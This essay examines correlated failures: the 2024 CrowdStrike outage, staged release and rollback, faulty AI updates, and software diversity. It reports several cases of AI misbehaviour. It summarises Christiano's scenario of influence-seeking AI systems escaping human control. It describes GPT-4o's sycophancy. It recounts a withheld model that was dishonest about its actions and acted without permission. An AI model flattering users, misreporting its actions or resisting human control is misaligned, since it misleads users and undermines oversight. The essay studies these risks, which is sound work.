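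An intermittent flaw is harder to find in testing but causes fewer failures in use. Suppose a certain prompt makes a model fail once in 1,000 attempts. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, whereas a single test machine could have exposed the flaw in Channel File 291. If people then used the prompt a million times, about 1,000 of the answers would be wrong, far fewer than if the flaw appeared every time. But those wrong answers would be scattered among normal ones and easier to miss.

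Recovery should also usually be easier, because once a provider withdraws a bad prompt, new conversations start without it. But an agent that has saved a false instruction in its memory file could read it again at every task, much as the crashed computers kept reading the faulty file on their disks.

Agents can also have dangerous privileges, such as permission to delete records or transfer money, without running in a kernel. The harness around a model is ordinary software, so a bad update to it can cause a deterministic crash that stops the service for every customer.

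## Why one vendor's error disrupted so many services

The CrowdStrike crash affected only a small share of the world's computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it hit 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group on internet policy, thought the share was 7% or 8%, but 8.5 million would be that large a share only if the world had about 110 million Windows machines, and it has far more. Yet the crash led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to call off surgery, and it disrupted emergency services in several countries.

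Microsoft pointed out that CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services, which explains much of the disruption but not why some services came back within hours and others took days. The disruption also depended on how many other organisations relied on those customers and how quickly people could repair the machines by hand. All of these factors contribute to systemic fragility, the tendency of a local fault to disrupt many services that depend on the same component.

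### Functions, dependence and repair

Falcon is a product for organisations, so few home computers ran it. CrowdStrike had 18.5% of the market for endpoint security (software that protects laptops, desktops and servers) in mid-2023, according to figures in The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*. The number of machines that crashed doesn't measure the disruption, because a crash on the server that assigns an airline's crews can ground hundreds of planes, while one on a home computer inconveniences a single household. Organisations that had installed Falcon on every machine also lost their spare machines.

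Organisations without Falcon could also lose services if their suppliers used it. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) noted in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process test results. Suppose a hospital relies on ten outside companies, and each has a 20% chance of using a particular security product. The chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A product with a fifth of the market could therefore disrupt most hospitals in some way, though losing one supplier out of ten may be only a nuisance.

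Repair was slow because many crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download the corrected file. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and, the day after the crash, released a tool for making a USB drive that could start and repair a machine. The drive saved time, but somebody had to plug it into each machine. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work. Customers worked in parallel, so each customer's wait depended on how many technicians it had per broken machine and whether they knew which machines to repair first. CrowdStrike reported on 31 July, twelve days after the crash, that 99% of systems were back online, according to *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (2024), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank.

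### Disruption at hospitals

Tully and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, were already scanning American hospitals' networks for signs of ransomware when the outage struck, so they had data from before, during and after it. Every three hours they sent messages to the internet addresses of hospitals that used the patient-records program Epic and counted the replies. They treated a hospital as disrupted if the count fell at least two standard deviations below its average for the previous two weeks. They also checked every two and a half hours whether the interfaces that other programs use to request patient records were working.

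Researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Four researchers then reviewed the 1,098 affected services and judged that 239, or 22%, were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitors, imaging systems and portals where staff look up records. More than half were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the disruptions detected by scans of internet addresses, about 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

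The outage affected less than 1% of machines, yet a third of hospitals counted as disrupted, since losing any one service was enough to count. Some hospitals also had unrelated faults that day, but these were probably a small part of the total, because the record interfaces failed about six times on an ordinary day before the outage and 128 times on 19 July. The scans could not show whether staff found a way to keep working or whether any patient was harmed.

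### Financial losses

The Foundation for American Innovation cites a cyber insurer's estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Airlines, health care and banking were among the worst affected. That is about $635 for each of the 8.5 million machines affected worldwide. If the estimate is right, the true average must be higher, because the estimate excludes smaller companies, public bodies and most organizations outside the United States. A technician's visit costs less than $635, so most of the loss probably came from interrupted business.

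Such totals don't show who finally paid. United Airlines filed an insurance claim over the outage, but its insurer told a federal court that third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Delta Air Lines suffered more than any other American airline. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. According to the Australian radio station 2LT, Delta says the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses but saved it $50 million on fuel. That is a net loss of $500 million, or about $70,000 per cancelled flight. The figures come from Delta, which is suing over the outage, and no court has tested them yet.

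Other airlines received the same faulty file as Delta but recovered sooner. Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike claimed in its own lawsuit that other major airlines were near normal by the following day, ASIS International reported. On either account, the faulty file alone can't explain how long Delta's disruption lasted.

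CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta for running outdated computer systems and refusing their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Both companies had an interest in saying so, since Delta was seeking damages. The comparison between airlines is only suggestive, because they may have had different numbers of Falcon machines doing different jobs.

### The Delta lawsuit

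Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta limits its liability, which its lawyer had already put at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. She dismissed several other claims, including product liability and deceptive business practices.

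The judge, quoted by Jonathan Stempel of Reuters, noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer". She did not rule on whether this was true. At that stage, a Georgia judge may dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail. But CrowdStrike's own analysis of the crash supports the allegation.

The two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026, and CrowdStrike could not yet estimate what it might have to pay, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report. A federal court had dismissed airline passengers' lawsuit against the company in June 2025, and their appeal was pending. Delta faces claims from its own customers, and a federal judge revived some of them in January 2026, as Caulder (2026) reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. The US government has closed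 its investigation of the airline's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

### Concentration or carelessness

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, blamed concentration in the technology industry and called CrowdStrike's error "just a spark" (EFF, 2024). It wanted regulators to enforce competition law more strictly so that customers could mix products and change suppliers easily. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly wrote that the outage showed "how concentration can create fragile systems".

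EFF's best evidence is an April 2024 CrowdStrike update that disrupted computers running Debian and Rocky Linux, two versions of the Linux operating system. The effect on each machine was similar to that of the July update, but hardly anyone noticed because few organisations ran Falcon on those systems. This is good evidence that the number of machines matters, but weaker evidence that CrowdStrike's market position does, since the same company made both errors and only the popularity of the operating system differed. CrowdStrike was also far from a monopoly, and a 50% limit like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would not have applied to it.

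The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that more vendors would help. It argues that a large security company protects its customers from attacks every day, and that errors like CrowdStrike's could happen more often with more vendors. It cites Schneider and Birman's finding that diversity multiplies the number of attacks that can succeed somewhere, but that finding concerns break-ins, not accidents that stop many services at once.

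Arithmetic supports part of each argument. Suppose every security vendor releases one disastrous update per decade, and each of a hospital's ten suppliers picks a vendor at random.

| Vendors of equal size | Bad updates per decade that hit at least one supplier | Average number of suppliers lost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

If each vendor fails once a decade on average, however many vendors there are, then having more of them makes disruptions more frequent, as the Foundation for American Innovation feared, but also smaller, as EFF hoped. A hospital is better off with many vendors if it can manage without one or two but not without all ten, and better off with few if losing any one would stop its work. This reasoning assumes that small vendors are as careful as large ones, which nobody has shown.

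The think tank also argues that the market was already correcting itself, because CrowdStrike's share price had fallen by a quarter and the company had every reason to avoid another mistake. But by the end of January 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded about $178 million in expenses from the incident, net of insurance, which is roughly a third of what Delta alone claims to have lost. CrowdStrike's figure excludes lost sales and any future damages, but a company that bears only a fraction of the harm from its errors has too little reason to prevent them.

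The Internet Governance Project traces the outage to an attempt to promote competition. Under pressure from European regulators, Microsoft gave other security companies access to the Windows kernel around the time of Windows Vista. This created a thriving market, but it also meant that errors by more companies could crash Windows. Still, CrowdStrike could have used its kernel access without sending new content to everyone at once.

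Delta and others blame careless release practices. In its lawsuit, the airline alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without routine testing or a staged rollout. Jason Arbon, a software tester quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, said that a well-run rollout would have crashed only a few airport machines. Careless release best explains the size of the initial crash, because even a dominant vendor can't disrupt all its customers with an update that most of them never receive. It does not explain why those customers included so many critical services, or why Delta took longer than its rivals to recover.

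Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told *The New Republic* that any vendor's security update could cause the same kind of outage. Six weeks before the CrowdStrike outage, one of the company's lawyers had told an audience in Washington that the industry could no longer tolerate systems with a single point of failure. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, doubted that companies would reduce the risk on their own, because they save too much by sharing a few suppliers. He suggested that governments set standards for limiting the damage, for instance by requiring systems to be divided into regions and able to keep running in a reduced form.

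### When society could not recover

Hospitals and airlines recovered in July 2024 because people could work without the failed machines for a while and knew how to repair them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future without those advantages in *What failure looks like* (2019).

In his scenario, companies, police forces and armies hand over more of their work to AI systems. Training favours systems that perform well, and it may produce some that seek influence for its own sake, because they can gain it by being helpful. Some of these systems fail badly early on. People correct the small failures, but the better they do this, the fewer medium-sized failures they see, so they get little warning of a large one. Eventually society reaches the point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

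A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then puts some of the systems in conditions unlike those of their training. Their failures make the emergency worse and cause other systems to fail. The systems that seek influence now have less reason to cooperate, because they can gain more by controlling the aftermath. A crashed Windows machine stays idle until someone repairs it, but these systems would keep acting, and people might be unable to get rid of them. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared them to 100 billion employees and said people would eventually be unable to reverse the change because almost everyone doing the work would oppose it.

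Ordinary flaws would be enough to cause the first half of this scenario, even if no system had bad goals, provided that society depended heavily on the systems and many of them failed together. The CrowdStrike outage is modest evidence that this can happen, since a mistake in one product interrupted medical care, travel and banking on the same day. It has no bearing on whether AI systems would come to seek influence.

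One reader of the essay thought no single story could capture most of the risk from AI, and suggested others, such as AI-run companies merging until one system controls a whole economy. Christiano replied that he was describing only what might happen if people failed to make AI systems try to do what their makers intend. Another reader worried that the essay sounded too gentle, because a journalist had taken "influence" to mean persuasion, when a system that seeks power could also use military force. Others pointed out that systems with different goals might fight each other instead of combining against people, though a society that depended on them could suffer badly either way.

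Hospitals have procedures for working without computers, but Tully and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals are often poorly prepared to follow these procedures, and that medical errors become more likely when they do. A fallback that looks adequate on paper may fail if staff rarely practise it. Christiano thought that keeping society able to cope would take a deliberate and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

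### Reliance on a few AI providers

Interruptions to AI services have become common. Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed problems that Americans reported to the website Downdetector from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Claude, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

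Part of the increase reflects growth in use, because the same fault produces more reports when more people use a service. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025. ChatGPT's median fell from 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, even though its audience was very large. The figures are therefore poor evidence that AI services in general have become less reliable, but better evidence that many people now notice when one stops.

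Three companies hold most of the market for the models behind AI agents, and many developers keep a second provider in reserve. The backup helps only if it is available when the first provider fails. If Claude's 39 disruption days and Gemini's seven were unrelated, they would overlap on about three days in the quarter.

Shared infrastructure could make such coincidences more frequent. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 reports in the United States, and one at Microsoft's cloud service nine days later led to nearly 96,000. Such faults can spread to AI services, and a developer who buys models from two companies may still depend on one cloud. Surges in demand are another danger. Ookla found that Claude's disruptions tended to cluster around them. If a large provider failed, its customers would cause such a surge by all turning to the remaining providers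 at the same time.

### Stopped service and faulty service

These statistics cover only failures that users notice. If a model keeps answering but some of its answers are wrong, the service appears to be working and nobody switches to a backup.

Wrong answers can do as much harm as an outage. Suppose a model answers ten million requests a day. A three-hour outage would leave about 1.25 million requests unanswered. A flaw that makes one answer in 1,000 wrong would produce 10,000 wrong answers a day, so it would take 125 days to affect as many requests. But everyone affected by the outage would know it, while many people who received wrong answers would already have acted on them.

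Christiano's essay includes an extreme version of this, which develops before the sudden breakdown. AI systems become very good at improving things that people can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, while the conditions those numbers are supposed to represent get worse. People can lose control in this way without an outage, and there may never be a moment when they agree that something has gone wrong.

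Withdrawing a flawed model would not undo the decisions its users had already made. If a hospital had used the model to summarise patients' records for 125 days, its staff would have to find the summaries and check them one by one, much as technicians went from machine to machine in July 2024.

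## Staged release and rollback, tested on faulty AI updates

The harm from a bad update depends partly on how many people receive it before anyone notices the fault. In a staged release, a vendor sends a change to a small share of users first and sends it to more only if no fault appears. In a rollback, the vendor restores the previous version. Together, they would almost certainly have kept the July 2024 crash small. They work less well on faults that are rare or hard to notice, and many faults in AI models are both.

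### How much harm a small trial prevents

A rough formula gives the number of failures before a vendor has withdrawn a change:

Failures = uses per hour × share of users exposed × failure rate × (hours to detect + hours to reverse)

Releasing an update to 1% of users first usually prevents less than 99% of the failures that a full release would cause, because a fault takes longer to detect when it produces fewer failures. Suppose a service handles a million uses an hour and the update fails once in 100 uses. One failure in 20 leads to a complaint, and staff investigate after 50 complaints, or 1,000 failures. That many failures occur in six minutes after a full release, but take ten hours in a 1% trial. If rolling back the update then takes an hour, another 10,000 failures occur in the full release and another 100 in the trial. The totals are 11,000 and 1,100, so the trial prevents 90% of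 the failures. However, the trial has to run for at least ten hours, or the vendor will widen the release before staff have enough complaints to investigate.

Crashes are much easier to detect. CrowdStrike can see when its sensors stop connecting, so it doesn't have to wait for complaints. The July file crashed machines soon after they received it. If the company had begun with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. A first stage of a few hundred machines would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

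A flaw that appears once in a million uses is much harder to catch. The chance that a trial of a million uses produces even one failure is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If a flaw causes an average of one failure per million uses, a trial of about three million uses has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. A large AI service can run a trial of that size, but somebody also has to recognise the failure. If users report one failure in 100, a trial of a million uses has only about a 1% chance of producing a report. After full release on a service with a billion uses a day, the same flaw would cause about 1,000 failures a day.

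A trial cannot reveal a flaw until something triggers it. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but early adopters could have run the flawed version for months without a crash, because no content yet needed the missing value. The company also needed to stage the file that triggered the flaw. Testers can make some triggers occur early, for instance by setting a test computer's clock to a future date, but only those they have thought of.

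Sometimes the size of a release triggers the fault. If 1% of AI agents run a new model, only about one in 10,000 meetings between agents involves two copies of it, so faults that need copies to interact will seldom appear. In the example based on *AgentWorm*'s figures, an outbreak died out if fewer than about 12% of agents ran the compliant model, so a trial on 5% of agents would look safe even though the full release could start an epidemic.

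### CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's remedies

CrowdStrike now releases detection content in stages, as it already did with program code. In testimony quoted in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, Adam Meyers told Congress that "we are now treating the content updates as code". New content first has to pass a small trial, called canary testing, and then moves through successively larger groups of machines, called rings. After each ring, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance before it continues the release or withdraws the content.

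Customers can also decide when their machines receive content. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), they can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or freeze a machine on one version. A hospital could update its office laptops first and its patient-record servers a day later. But customers who wait depend on others to go first. If every operator of critical machines waits, the early rings will contain few machines like theirs, and a fault that affects only such machines will reach them all at once.

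The sensor can now also detect that a machine is crashing repeatedly and start it in a restricted mode without a technician. In 2024, repairing the machines took far longer than detecting the fault, so this may be the most valuable of the changes for any fault that gets past the rings.

Microsoft has pressed other security vendors to do the same. In November 2024 it said it would require them to release all their updates gradually, Geller (2026) reported in Cybersecurity Dive. Since 1 April 2025, antivirus companies have had to meet new reliability rules to keep the right to sign drivers, the components through which their products work in the kernel, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). In August 2025 Microsoft released a recovery tool that can deliver a repair to Windows machines that cannot start. Technicians had no such tool in 2024 and had to fix many machines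 by hand.

A larger project aims to move security products out of the kernel. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft made a platform for this generally available on Windows 11. It lets ordinary programs monitor files, processes and system settings and block suspicious events, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Eight products are due to adopt it by mid-2027, including Falcon in the first quarter. Geller had reported in March that customers might wait years. Vendors do not have to use the platform, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

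Moving security software out of the kernel makes each failure less severe, but it does not reduce the number of machines that receive a bad update. It may also make failures harder to notice, since a computer that keeps working without its security program looks normal to its user.

Experts Geller interviewed doubted that security products could leave the kernel entirely. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, said that a kernel driver can stop a malicious process before it does anything, while an ordinary program may detect it too late. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, warned that malware has a better chance of disabling a security program that runs at the same level as the malware. Microsoft's platform partly addresses Yosifovich's concern by letting ordinary programs block events. But Alex Ionescu of CrowdStrike said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon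 already has, so part of the sensor will evidently stay in the kernel.

### The cost of waiting

A staged release also delays protection. Machines still waiting for a security patch remain vulnerable, and attackers can study the released patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a warning from Google that attackers now use AI to study patches in this way. The first stage of a patch may therefore increase the danger to everyone in the later stages.

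AI has also multiplied the number of patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, said emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

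Several large organisations had outages that month. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that systems at the National Security Agency had failed to restart after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build many websites. The agency had described the work as routine maintenance, and officials saw no sign that the outages were connected.

Rushed patching does not explain all of these failures. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that Microsoft traced an outage of its email and office services on 11 November partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix. The company had begun installing the fix in the summer, so the defect had gone unnoticed through months of use.

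Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on which is riskier, installing it immediately or waiting. Suppose a patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling every machine that installs it, a one-day trial would reveal this, and an attack on the unpatched machines would do equal damage. Waiting a day is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack that day is below 1 in 1,000. This is probably true for most flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck said in The Straits Times that of 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, researchers knew of attacks on 1,363, or about 1.4%. However, it is hard to know in advance which flaws will be attacked, and the count leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

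Crashes usually appear within minutes, so a first stage of an hour or two catches most of them and barely delays the patch. Each further day helps only with slower and rarer faults, while the cumulative risk of an attack grows. Even an urgent patch can usually wait for a short trial, which CrowdStrike's file would have failed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies also try updates on a few users first, but they may not be able to tell from the results whether a model has become worse. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

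The fault came from training. OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

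OpenAI's automated tests of the finished model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday.

The GPT-4o user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A sycophantic model may well score better with users than a sound one, so the trial was probably misleading, whereas CrowdStrike's four early releases were only uninformative. A trial with ten times as many users would have given the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

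By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. By then the sycophantic version had been in service for four or five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The rollback improved later answers but could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

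OpenAI said that in future it would test for sycophancy, block a release over bad behaviour even if the measurements looked good, and announce small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. Saying little may have slowed detection, since users who know about a change can more easily connect it with what they are seeing.

### Three changes to Claude Code

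Anthropic took much longer to trace the faults it introduced in March and April 2026 into Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes to the harness. None of them changed the model weights, so companies that used the same models through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why Anthropic's tests did not stop it |
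|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Less intelligent answers | They showed only a slight loss, which the company accepted in return for speed |
| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Forgetfulness and repetition | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Worse code | They were too narrow to show a 3% drop |

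Anthropic intended the second change to make it cheaper to resume a session after a long break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. The new code should have deleted old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with almost no record of why it had made its earlier edits.

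The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Finding the cause took over a week. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, because testing a different version can miss faults that customers will encounter.

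The three changes started and ended on different dates and reached different users, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first tell them from ordinary variation in feedback. As in a staged release, each change reached some users and not others. Staging is useful only if someone compares users who have a change with those who don't, and overlapping changes make that comparison difficult. The company now plans gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

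Small declines are hard to detect even in a clean comparison. Suppose a model completes 80% of programming tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 77%. A company would have to test each version on about 2,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 tasks per version, it would probably miss the drop.

Customers noticed the decline in Claude Code before Anthropic could reproduce it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight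 away. Her findings closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified.

Few customers keep and study such records. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that someone working directly with the tool can notice and correct a drop in quality, but that errors in an automated pipeline are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan reported that Kennedy also warned that novices would not catch the flaws. Any faulty code that novices had accepted remained in their programs after Anthropic's fixes.

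Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. A bug lowered the quality of some answers from two Claude models between 26 August and 5 September 2025, according to a company notice quoted in Willison (2025).

### Faults that reach the next model

A rollback requires a sound earlier version, which may not exist if a fault developed over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI saw little cause for alarm, but months later it traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

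The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it trained models on text that models had written, including text that mentioned goblins. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company could remove the reward signal and filter the data for later models, but for GPT-5.5 it had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. Such an instruction would be weak protection against a dangerous habit, because the tendency would still be in the weights and every other product built on them would need its own instruction.

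In September 2026, OpenAI caught a more serious fault before release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release planned for October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). After the GPT-4o episode, the company had promised to make decisions of this kind. Cancelling a model at this stage is expensive for the developer, but customers have no update to roll back.

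### Easier to reverse, harder to notice

| | CrowdStrike's file (2024) | GPT-4o update (2025) | Claude Code's deleted reasoning (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | Crashed machines | User feedback and internal data | Scattered complaints |
| From release to withdrawal or fix | 78 minutes | About four days until the rollback began | 15 days |
| Repair | By hand on many machines | About 24 hours on OpenAI's servers | A new version of the program |
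| Harm that remained | Cancelled flights and operations | Decisions based on bad advice | Faulty code |

OpenAI reversed its update in a day without visiting anyone's computer, which CrowdStrike could not do. But OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault, and Anthropic took about two weeks to find and fix the worst of its bugs. If these cases are typical, most of the harm from a faulty AI update occurs before the company decides to withdraw it. Faster rollback would then help less than better detection, such as testing for known kinds of bad behaviour and keeping some users on the old version for comparison.

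AI companies can change their products quickly through system prompts, much as CrowdStrike could through content updates. Training new weights takes a long time and ends in formal tests, while an engineer can edit a system prompt in minutes. This speed helped OpenAI on the Sunday night, because every user already had the sycophantic model and trying the correction on a few of them first would have left the rest with the fault for longer. Anthropic tested its limit on answer length for several weeks before release, but the tests were too narrow to show that the change made the product worse. The company now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, just as CrowdStrike began testing its content updates the way it tests code.

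A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights. It can first offer the model from its own servers and watch for faults, but after publication it can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch. Many will not, as happened with the patch for Slammer. Some will have trained the flawed version further for their own purposes and would have to repeat that work.

Published weights have the advantage that nobody can change a downloaded copy remotely. A hospital running such a copy on its own computers could not have received a faulty update like GPT-4o's overnight, but it would have to find any flaws and replace the model itself.

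## Diversity as a protection against shared flaws

A staged release limits the harm from a bad update only if somebody recognises the fault during the trial. Otherwise, the fault reaches everyone who uses the software, and only people who use different software avoid it.

Software can come to differ between computers in three ways. People may choose different products, as when some companies run Windows and others Linux. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), a simulation study, calls this natural diversity because it often emerges from competition between vendors. An organisation may also pay separate teams to write versions of the same program from one specification, which is called N-version programming. In artificial diversity, a computer randomly changes hidden details of each copy of a program without changing what the program does. Artificial diversity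 takes the least work, since nobody has to write or learn a second program, but it works against fewer kinds of flaw.

### How a random memory layout stops an attack

Many attacks exploit a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters but never checks the length of the name it receives. If an attacker sends a longer name, the excess overwrites whatever lies next in memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program should run next. The attacker can replace that address with the address of other code, which the program then runs.

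To take control of a program through a memory flaw, an attacker often has to know where in memory the code they want to run is. If every copy of the program has the same layout, an address that works on one computer works on all of them. The operating system can prevent this by placing the parts of the program at random locations each time it starts. The attacker's address will then usually point to the wrong data or to memory the program isn't allowed to use. The attacker can still trigger the flaw and crash the program, but usually can't gain control of it.

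Even modest variation among machines can greatly slow a worm. The number of machines infected with the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. If the worm had also had to guess which of 65,536 possible memory layouts each machine used, doubling would have taken more than six days. Engineers would have had time to block it, although it would have crashed many of the databases it attacked.

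According to *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, about two-thirds of worm attacks used buffer overflows, and random memory layouts would block most of these. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, in *Software diversity*, agreed that such methods can be very effective against attacks that corrupt memory, but noted that nobody had shown them to improve security in general. A random layout does not stop someone who has stolen a password. It would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash either, because a program that reads past the end of its data is likely to crash under most layouts.

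A random memory layout also has to stay secret. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, pointed out that researchers had already defeated such layouts remotely. It proposed a design that needs no secrets. A server runs two variants of a program and sends every request to both. No memory address is valid in both variants, so an attack that relies on a particular address must fail in at least one. A monitor detects the failure and restarts both variants before the attacker receives any output.

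Cox and colleagues consider a defense successful if an attack that could have stolen data causes nothing worse than a shutdown. A bank might agree, but an attacker who wants to silence an emergency phone line could do so with a shutdown.

### A threshold for market share

Geer thought a single platform became much more dangerous at a 43% share, a figure that came from a simulation in Sean Gorman's research. *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks* describes the simulation, which treated an attack as a predator and computers as its prey, with computers that ran other software as prey it could not catch. The paper left real networks and real market shares to future work.

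The share of vulnerable machines needed to sustain an outbreak probably differs between worms. In the epidemic equation that includes cleaning, an outbreak dies out if this share is below g/b, where g is the rate at which people clean infected machines and b is the worm's infection rate in a complete monoculture. The threshold would be 43% if g were 0.43 times b. For a worm that spreads twice as fast, with the same cleaning rate, it would be 21.5%.

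The Code Red worm is a counterexample to the idea that diversity protects against shared flaws. According to *Diversity as defense* (2004), a message on a mailing list for network operators, Microsoft's software ran on only 23% or 24% of internet servers when the worm struck. The writer concluded that a flaw in one vendor's product can do heavy damage even in a competitive market.

That discussion began when a researcher who signed as sean asked whether diversity was a realistic defence. One person replied that if ten products each had a tenth of the market, an attacker who picked a target blindly would fail nine times in ten. But that person thought the market would never split that way, because vendors make it too hard for customers to leave.

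Neti and colleagues measured how far the diversity of software in use falls short of the number of options available. In 2011, three desktop operating systems had shares of 91%, 6% and 3%. By a measure ecologists use for species, that was only as diverse as having 1.2 equally common systems.

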